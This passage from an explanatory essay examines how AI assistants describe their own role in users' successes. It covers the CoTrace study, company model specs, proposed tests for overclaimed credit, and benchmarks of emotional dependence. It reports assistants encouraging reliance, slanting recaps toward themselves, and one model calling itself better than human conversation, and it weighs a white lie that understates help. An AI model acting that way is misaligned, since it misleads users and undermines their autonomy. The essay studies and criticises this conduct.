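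If people overclaim because they remember their own part best, users may also underestimate an assistant. Kim and colleagues built a tool called CoTrace, published in May 2026, that can check this for finished pieces of work. It relies on language models to do the reading, and works in four steps:

1. It picks out what the user and the model were trying to produce, and breaks each message into small actions. It labels an action as shaping the work (proposing an aim or a constraint), executing it, or neither.
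2. It lists the requirements that the finished work had to meet, such as "include a rest stop after lunch", and records who created, revised or deleted each one.
3. It looks for earlier actions that influenced each requirement and labels the connection direct, implicit or absent.
4. It adds up the influence scores for each party.

The sum in the last step is

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r), over all actions a that p took in role ρ

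Here p is the user or the model, ρ (rho) is the role (shaping or executing), r is a requirement, and I(a → r) is the influence of action a on that requirement. Adding these totals over all requirements gives each party's share of the shaping and the execution.

If the assistant proposed keeping Maya's CV to one page, CoTrace would give the assistant direct credit for that requirement. If Maya demanded one page after seeing a long draft from the assistant, CoTrace would credit the requirement to her, with some indirect influence from the assistant. The tool was more than 90% accurate on samples the researchers checked by hand.

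Kim and colleagues analysed 638 pieces of work from public conversations about writing, programming, data analysis and planning. People mostly decided what they wanted and the models produced it, with models doing 11% to 26% of the goal-shaping and 96% to 99% of the execution. In data analysis, though, the models eventually created more of the individual requirements than the users did.

Vague instructions leave more of the decisions to the assistant. In simulations where one model played the user, the assistant created 31% of the requirements under ordinary conditions and 70% when the simulated user gave only loose hints. Someone who feels too low to do more than paste in a CV and type "make this better" may leave many of the decisions to the assistant without noticing.

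The researchers then showed ten frequent AI users CoTrace's analysis of their own work. The participants, in five pairs, each planned one trip with a model and another with their human partner. They rated their own and the model's contributions to the trip planned with the model on five-point scales, before and after seeing the analysis.

| Contribution | Average change after seeing the analysis |
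|---|---|
| Own execution | −1.8 |
| Model's execution | +0.5 |
| Own goal-shaping | +0.2 |
| Model's goal-shaping | −0.4 |

If CoTrace is right, participants had given themselves too much credit for carrying out the work and the model too little. One said they agreed with the result but "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". Nine of the ten said the tool had made them notice something new about the collaboration. An honest assistant may therefore have to tell users that it did more than they thought. Maya needs the opposite correction when she credits it with her recovery.

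The ratings for goal-shaping moved slightly the other way. On average, people ended up giving themselves a little more credit for the ideas and the model a little less, although individuals changed their minds in both directions. For Maya's CV, an accurate answer might be that the assistant wrote most of the sentences and she decided what they should be about, which is more informative than a single percentage.

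The study had only ten participants and no comparison group. The researchers also warn that participants may have moved their ratings towards the on-screen scores, whether or not those scores were right. CoTrace deals only with who shaped a piece of work. It can't show whether the CV got Maya the interview, and if her sister suggested the best line over the phone, the tool would credit Maya because she typed it.

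Even when people agree about who did what, they may disagree about who deserves credit. Jessica He, Stephanie Houde and Justin Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, surveyed 155 knowledge workers about writing with a human or AI partner. The credit the workers gave depended on the type and amount of contribution and on who took the initiative. They consistently gave an AI less credit than a human for the same contribution. So a user who says "I wrote it, the AI just helped" may know exactly what the AI did and think it counts for less.

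Kim and colleagues saw a sharper disagreement when two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, used CoTrace to review how students had used AI on an assignment. The two noticed broadly similar patterns of AI use, but one gave a student 0 and the other left the same student's mark at 100. Ye argues that a record of contributions is only evidence, and that the norms of the setting must determine how much credit someone should lose. Ye adds that workers often hide their use of AI because admitting it makes them look lazy. Maya may have the same reason to hope that her assistant calls the CV her own work, especially if she is about to show the conversation to a colleague.

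### Whether the assistant should understate its help

People who learned that a pill had calmed them lost much of their improvement, so it might be kinder for the assistant to play down its part. If it rewrote most of Maya's CV, it could tell her that the CV was basically hers already and that it had only tidied the wording, much as parents tell a four-year-old that she made the cake. Maya would feel better about her next job search, and it is hard to say who would be harmed.

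Therapists do something similar. Judith Beck's textbook *Cognitive Behavior Therapy* advises them to ask patients who feel better why they think that is, and to reinforce, where possible, the idea that patients improved their mood by changing how they think and act. If a patient credits a new medication, the therapist can agree that it may have helped and ask what the patient has also been doing differently. This emphasizes the patient's own efforts without denying the medication any credit. The emphasis is usually fair, because much of cognitive therapy consists of things patients do between sessions.

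The assistant can copy this without saying anything false. It could tell Maya that it rewrote most of the sentences, then spend longer on the interview, which she did alone, and on the weeks when she kept applying after rejections. This should give her most of the confidence the lie would have. Nobody seems to have tested whether lying about an assistant's help would add anything.

The lie also causes problems that the textbook's approach avoids. If Maya scrolls up and discovers that the assistant wrote nearly all of a CV it had called hers, she has reason to doubt every other encouraging thing it told her, including the true ones. If she never discovers it, she may apply for her next job without help and send a weak CV. And since an assistant gives similar answers to millions of people, its habits become known. Once users had heard that assistants play down their help, they would doubt even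 an honest "I only fixed two commas."

A human therapist who shaded the truth would at least know the patient well and might discuss the decision with a supervisor. An assistant usually can't tell whether Maya is fragile or just being modest, so it would be deciding with little evidence that she is better off not knowing what happened.

The argument for understatement is stronger when nobody has asked about the assistant's help. If Maya writes that her sister got her through the spring and doesn't mention the assistant, it doesn't need to remind her about the CV. But if she asks "did I actually write this?", the assistant should tell her the truth, because answering a direct question falsely is different from letting a generous remark about someone else stand.

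A crisis can also justify delaying a full account. A user who writes at three in the morning that the chatbot is the only thing keeping them alive needs a crisis line and, if possible, a person in the room before a careful discussion of causes. But the chatbot still shouldn't agree that it is the only thing, since that would make it harder to persuade the user to call anyone.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

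Anthropic published its current document on how its models should behave, a constitution for Claude, in January 2026. OpenAI rewrote its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. The new Spec is built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

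Anthropic's standard of honesty rules out even white lies, so Claude may not tell Maya that it only tidied a CV it had rewritten. The standard also rules out "false impressions intentionally created via technically true statements or selective framings", which comes close to describing an account in which an assistant credits itself with a user's success. Claude may still choose what to emphasise and put things compassionately, as long as it doesn't mislead.

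The word "intentionally" leaves a gap. If training has made a model more likely to leave out Maya's sister, it is hard to say that anything intended the false impression, but Maya is still misled. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises OpenAI's standard in terms that don't depend on intention, as truthfulness about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". That covers the CV edit and the doubts about the sleep routine, but less obviously the sister. In August 2026 OpenAI also added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to its *Model Release Notes*.

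Anthropic's test for reliance is whether users would endorse it if they thought it over. Maya might be happy to rely on Claude for CVs for the rest of her life but unhappy to find that she couldn't get through a bad evening without it. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to give that support and also help the person find other sources of it.

OpenAI has a firmer rule for some of this language. In October 2025 it added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages anything that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section is root-level, so neither users nor developers who build on OpenAI's models can switch it off. "I understood you when nobody else did" seems to clearly breach it. "I fixed your sleep" is less clear, because it might make Maya more reliant on the assistant without comparing it with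 other people. The new Spec's emphasis on human agency is more relevant there. Newsroom America describes this value as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves", and someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot fixed her sleep understands her own life a little less well.

That value also bears on understating help. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so puts its own judgement in place of the user's. The model may raise things a person might have overlooked, such as that they could regret sending an angry email, but it should leave the decision to them. If the assistant hid how much it had helped Maya in order to protect her confidence, it would be making a decision for her without telling her.

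Anthropic tells Claude not to "actively optimize for engagement or reliance" and wants people to return to it only as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to putting users' benefit ahead of revenue or time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Someone must still decide which time is beneficial, and a company that hopes users will renew their subscriptions has a financial interest in the answer.

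The American Psychological Association's ethics code is more concrete. It requires psychologists to end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, and forbids them to ask current therapy clients for testimonials. Under the first rule, a psychologist whose client had recovered as Maya has would be discussing an end to therapy. Neither company asks its assistant to suggest that users who are well cancel their subscriptions. That would be an odd thing to ask of a general tool that also edits CVs, but less odd for a companion chatbot sold as emotional support.

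thezvi describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic puts more weight on Claude's character. In the same review, thezvi complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. Giving credit can be difficult. Telling Maya that the assistant wrote most of her CV is honest, but it may leave her less sure that she can act for herself, and a list of values doesn't settle how to tell her.

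Writing a standard down also doesn't make a model meet it. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version that its released models did not yet fully follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) later reported compliance in the mid-to-high 80s per cent for the more recent GPT-5 models. The tests range from conflicting instructions to tone and came before the October rewrite, so a model could score well on them and still tell Maya that its sleep routine was the turning point.

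## How to test for overclaimed credit and correct it

To test whether an assistant gives itself too much credit, a developer needs cases in which someone knows who helped. Nobody knows why Maya got better, so her own six months can't be used. The developer can use an invented six months instead, because its writer decides who did what and how much of it the assistant sees. Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind, so the results in these examples are also invented.

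### The swap test

A swap test shows whether an assistant gives itself more credit than it gives a friend for the same help.

1. Write a record of someone's difficult months, with several helpers and a good ending.
2. Make two copies. In one, the assistant edits the CV and suggests a sleep routine. In the other, a friend does both, on the same dates and in the same words.
3. Ask the assistant to look back over each copy, in a new conversation each time.
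4. Replace "I" or the friend's name with "Helper A", and have graders estimate what percentage of the credit each account gives to Helper A.
5. Subtract the friend's percentage from the assistant's for each pair, and average the differences.

The percentages describe how an account reads, not what caused the recovery.

Suppose that over 200 pairs the accounts give the assistant 34% of the credit on average and the friend 22%, a gap of 12 points. If the gap has a standard deviation of 40 points across pairs, the standard error of the average is 40/√200, or about 2.83. The 95% interval is 12 ± 1.96 × 2.83, or about 6.5 to 17.5 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large.

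That calculation assumes 200 unrelated scenarios. If the writers made ten pairs from each of 20 templates, and results from the same template had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would nearly double and the interval would run from about 1 to 23.

A gap can also arise without bias, because the assistant may have details of its own edit but only a passing remark about the friend's. Both copies therefore need equally full descriptions of the help. Another copy could attribute the help to a rival company's assistant. If that assistant also got 34%, the model would be favouring AI help in general rather than its own.

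A gap of zero doesn't prove honesty either, because an assistant would pass even if it gave 34% of the credit to anyone who had suggested a useless sleep routine.

### The dose test

A dose test would catch that assistant because it varies how much the assistant did and keeps the rest of the record the same.

| What the record shows the assistant did | What an accurate account could say |
|---|---|
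| Chatted about films and recipes | It had no known part in the new job |
| Suggested a sleep routine that Maya says she never tried | It made a suggestion she didn't use |
| Corrected two typos in the CV | It made a small edit that probably mattered little |
| Rewrote the CV, which Maya sent | It may well have helped |
| Rewrote the CV, which the employer says won her the interview | Without it she probably wouldn't have had that interview |

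Graders estimate the assistant's share of the credit without knowing which version they are reading. The share should be close to zero in the top two rows and rise from there. Nobody can say exactly what it should be in the other rows, so the test checks only whether it starts near zero and then rises.

If an assistant claims 20% of the credit when it did nothing and 50% when its help was decisive, the 20% is overclaimed. An assistant that claims nothing in the first case but only 5% in the second understates its help. A developer who penalised every claim of credit would probably produce the second assistant, and it would do well on a swap test.

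The main weakness of this test is that invented records are clearer than real ones. Few users say that they never tried the sleep routine. Some versions should therefore leave it unclear whether Maya tried it, and graders should reward the assistant for asking her or admitting that it doesn't know.

### The omission test

For this test, the record contains five contributions: the assistant's CV edit, the sister's calls, the running, the applications and a friend's tip about the vacancy. Each comes up equally often in the chats. The developer asks the assistant to look back in about 80 words and notes which contributions it includes.

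An account that short has to leave things out, so a single omission means little. The score is the gap, over many records, between how often the accounts mention the assistant's help and how often they mention other people's. If the CV edit appears in 90 accounts out of 100 and the sister's calls in 55, the assistant is favouring itself by 35 points.

An account can mention everyone and still be slanted, as in "Your sister phoned and you went running, but our talks turned things around." Graders should therefore also note who or what the account presents as the cause of the recovery. It helps to run the test twice, once giving the assistant all the chats and once giving it only its stored memory. If the account omits the sister only in the second run, the problem is in the stored memory.

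### The memory check

The assistant's memory needs a longer test. A volunteer uses the assistant for six months and keeps a private diary of who helped with what. Each month, researchers compare the diary with what the assistant has stored. They mark each helpful act as correctly recorded, missing, credited to the wrong helper, or recorded with more certainty than the volunteer expressed.

Suppose the diary lists ten helpful acts, five by the assistant and five by other people. By June, the assistant's memory contains all five of its own acts but only two of the others. If it relied on that memory, it would credit itself with five acts out of seven, or 71%, when its true share was half.

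Volunteers who write about their helpers every evening may also mention them to the assistant more often, which would make the assistant's memory look better than usual. A scripted user avoids that problem, but a script that compresses six months into an afternoon may not trigger the background rewriting of memory that a real product does. Researchers may also see only a summary of what the system remembers.

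### Who does the grading

Thousands of accounts are too many for human graders, so most developers would use a language model as the judge, and such judges can be biased. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used three models from different companies to judge chatbots' replies for manipulative habits. The Gemini judge was more lenient towards Gemini models than the other two judges were when rating whether chatbots favoured their own maker's products. A judge from the assistant's own model family could be similarly lenient in a swap test.

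Judges are also inconsistent. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) had one model judge the same 240 conversations three times, and it gave the same verdict every time for only 82.5% of them. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) uses a panel of three judges instead, and reports that all three gave different ratings in about 1.57% of cases. This figure understates disagreement because it leaves out every case in which two judges outvoted the third.

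People are biased graders too. They tend to give an AI less credit than a human for the same contribution, so hiding the helper's identity is useful whoever does the grading.

### A trial on people

These four tests examine what an assistant writes. Researchers would need a randomised trial to learn how the assistant's accounts of its help affect users, and the experiment with the fake herbal pill is a good model.

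Suppose 1,200 jobseekers use the same assistant for eight weeks to improve their applications. Researchers then randomly give each person one of three accounts of their progress. The first is an honest account. The second includes only true events but dwells on the assistant's edits and leaves out most of the other helpers. The third is a plain list of dates and documents. Everyone has had access to the same help, so later differences between the groups should come from the accounts.

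| Outcome | Measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | How much of the progress people credit to themselves, the assistant and others | Straight after the account |
| Self-efficacy | Confidence, from 0 to 100, in writing the next application alone | Before the account, straight after and a week later |
| Coping without the assistant | An application written without AI, marked by someone who doesn't know the person's group | A week later |
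| Return visits | Visits to the assistant, with free access to an equally good rival | Over the next eight weeks |

The return visits can be interpreted only alongside the other results. If people who read the slanted account came back more often, felt less confident and wrote worse applications alone, that would point to dependence. If they came back more often but coped just as well, and ignored the rival, that would look more like loyalty. If they gave the assistant more credit and nothing else changed, the suspected progression from credit to dependence would have stopped at an early step.

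With 400 people in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered small. The pill experiment had about 20 people in each group, so it could have detected only large effects.

Researchers can't explain the whole purpose beforehand without affecting the results. They can tell participants that the accounts will differ in emphasis and that everyone will receive the full record at the end. After sharing that record, they should measure participants' confidence again, because an explanation may not undo the effect of a slanted account. A company shouldn't run this trial as a routine product test on users who haven't agreed to it.

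Starting with job applications would be safer than starting with recovery from depression, since a weak application does less harm than a relapse. The researchers should exclude people in crisis and those with no support besides a chatbot. Nobody should lose access to the assistant against their will, and a clinician independent of the developer should be able to stop the trial. The chats will also describe relatives and friends who never agreed to take part, so the researchers should remove names and keep as little of the chats as they can.

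### What existing tests cover

Several published tests measure habits related to overclaiming credit. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, studied how models respond to people who treat them as companions. They identified recurring behaviours in 53 Reddit posts and used those behaviours to produce 368 prompts. Four models answered each prompt once, and a fifth rated the answers on ten traits, such as excessive agreement or directing the user to another person. All four models encouraged companionship more than they set limits.

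In one prompt, a user with anxiety and depression calls the conversations "a life-saver". In the published excerpts, Phi-4 recommends a mental health professional and Claude-4 tells the user that their feelings are valid. None of the ten traits covers whether a reply accepts, questions or shares the credit. An eleventh trait covering this would be easy to add, because prompts like this one already exist.

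DarkBench contains 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour. Its "user retention" category covers attempts to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. Across 14 models, most of them from 2024, the judges found this in 77% of replies, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. They found "sneaking", where a summary or rewrite changes the meaning of the user's text, in an average of 79%. A slanted recap is similar to sneaking, but DarkBench has no category for who gets the credit.

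In October 2025, OpenAI described its tests for emotional reliance, which look for exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. On a set of difficult conversations, automated graders found that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI's description doesn't mention claims of credit.

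Two newer benchmarks cover more current models. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checked 26 models' replies to 969 opening messages against nine rules. About a third of the messages were real messages to ChatGPT, and the rest were rewritten from real ones. When a message gave a model the chance to present itself as a source of comfort or a replacement for human connection, the models did so 63% of the time on average. Grok-4.7 broke the fewest rules overall, in 13.8% of checks, compared with 19.2% for GPT-6-Astra and 28.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. The models broke the rules more often in longer conversations, which the researchers keep secret so that developers can't train on them. A test for overclaimed credit would also need to keep its conversations secret.

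ImpactBench is much larger, with 809 measures and 48,540 simulated conversations. Its section on emotional dependence includes measures of whether a model claims to understand the user in a way others can't, or refers to shared memories. The ten models avoided the harmful behaviours in that section only 35.0% of the time, though the simulated users were trying to provoke those behaviours. One simulated user kept pressing Gemini 3.7 Flash to compare itself with the user's sister, and it eventually described itself as a more responsive outlet than "a flawed human conversation".

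None of the nine rules in EUDAIMONIA concerns credit, nor does anything in ImpactBench's section on emotional dependence. But ImpactBench accepts proposals from outside researchers, who must supply a scenario, a yes-or-no scoring rule and evidence that the behaviour matters. An omission test would fit that format well.

### Detecting risk in real conversations

*From Reliance to Overreliance*, from November 2026, examines real conversations instead of prompts. Five people coded 114 transcripts that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. The coders looked for 14 behaviours related to overreliance, such as letting the AI judge one's feelings, and 35 kinds of harm. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, and five transcripts contained 60.7% of the messages with these behaviours. A visible harm appeared in 10.5% of the transcripts.

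One participant told a companion, "You saved me and helped keep me alive." None of the 49 codes covers who gets the credit in such a message or how the companion responds. The 14 behaviours are also user behaviours, so a detector for them would miss an assistant that claimed credit unprompted.

The researchers then tested whether open language models could find the behaviours automatically. At least one setup did so satisfactorily for 12 of the 14, but the test sets contained one real case for every four other messages. Real cases are much rarer in practice. For example, claims that the AI was uniquely understanding or irreplaceable appeared in only 16 of 12,726 user messages.

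Suppose a detector finds 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2.5% of other messages. In the researchers' test sets, 90% of its flags would be correct. In the full set of messages, only about 4% would be correct, with about 14 correct flags and 318 false ones. A detector for claims of credit would have the same problem if such claims are rare. It could still help researchers choose transcripts to read, but if a product interrupted users at every flag, most of the interruptions would be mistaken.

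### Why simulated users can mislead

Running the trial on simulated jobseekers, played by language models, would be cheaper and safer. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) show why the results could be wrong in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*. They simulated 23,400 conversations and measured how often users treated the assistant as having a mind, for instance by asking it what it thought.

The share of such messages depended heavily on which model played the user. It was 17.8% with GPT-6-luna and 52.9% with OSim-8B, a model trained to imitate people. It varied much less with the model that played the assistant, from 32.2% to 35.4%. Describing the user as anxious about close relationships raised the share by 24.0 percentage points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user, but by only 1.6 when GPT-6.1 Sol did.

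Telling the assistant to put the user's comfort first and go along with them made almost no difference to the simulated users. Yan and colleagues warn against concluding from this that such an assistant is safe for people, citing earlier research in which an AI's characteristics mattered much more to real people than to simulated ones. A simulated trial of slanted accounts might therefore find no harm because language models don't lose confidence the way people do.

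Simulation has the clear advantage that the researchers could pair a distressed user with an assistant instructed not to suggest human help, which would be unethical with a real person. It also causes less trouble in the swap, dose and omission tests, because they score what the assistant writes about a fixed record. For the memory check, developers should have several models play the user and report each model's results separately.

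### Corrections

No published study has tested a correction for overclaimed credit, though some evidence comes from related problems. The most direct correction is to give lower ratings in training to replies in which the assistant overclaims credit. Graders would reward honest accounts that name the assistant's real contribution, so that the model doesn't just learn to avoid the word "I".

Developers can change similar behavior quickly. Huang and colleagues found that the failure rate of Grok models on their checks fell from 67.3% to 13.8% in 19 months, although they don't report what the company changed.

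How well a penalty works depends heavily on how many self-crediting replies the graders catch. In the earlier example of training on users' ratings, the share of these replies rose from 5% to 51%. Suppose graders catch four out of five of them and subtract 0.06 from their reward, twice the advantage that the ratings gave them. The kinds they catch almost disappear, but the kinds they miss grow from 1% of replies to about 17%. The total is much lower than 51% but still more than three times the original 5%, and nearly all of it is now of the kinds that graders miss. Similarly, the filters that Williams and colleagues tried let subtler manipulation through.

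Another correction is to store better notes. A memory might now hold this:

> The sleep routine helped Maya recover.

It could instead hold this:

> On 3 February, the assistant suggested a sleep routine. On 9 April, Maya wrote that it might have helped a bit. She said in several chats that her sister phones every week.

The longer note records the source, the doubt and the other helper. The memory check could show whether such notes keep these details through six months of rewriting. They also reduce privacy, because the company would store more information about a sister who never signed up. Maya should be able to delete that information.

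Products could also show users the record behind a recap, with a link from each claim to the chat that supports it. Kim and colleagues' CoTrace comes closest to a tested version, but only ten people tried it, and it covers finished work rather than recoveries. For a recovery, links could even make matters worse, because a recap with 60 links to chats and none to phone calls would look thoroughly documented but still leave out Maya's sister.

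Asking the user first might help with that. *From Reliance to Overreliance* suggests that when users repeatedly let an AI judge their feelings, it could ask for their view before giving its own. Before writing a recap, an assistant could similarly ask Maya who and what had helped her. Researchers haven't tested this either, but it would take almost no effort and would bring in helpers that no chat had mentioned.

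### The law

Laws on manipulation and emotional dependence would seldom apply to a slanted recap. The EU's AI Act, as Kran and colleagues note, bans manipulative techniques that impair people's choices. The ban, which has applied since February 2025, covers only techniques that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, and a subscription that Maya renews out of misplaced gratitude probably falls short of that. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it was a person, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. It sets no standard for how a chatbot describes its own help. China's internet regulator addressed dependence more directly in December 2025, when it published draft rules for humanlike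 AI services that would bar providers from making users' dependence a design goal. That rule would be hard to apply to an assistant that learned to claim credit from users' ratings, without anyone designing it to.
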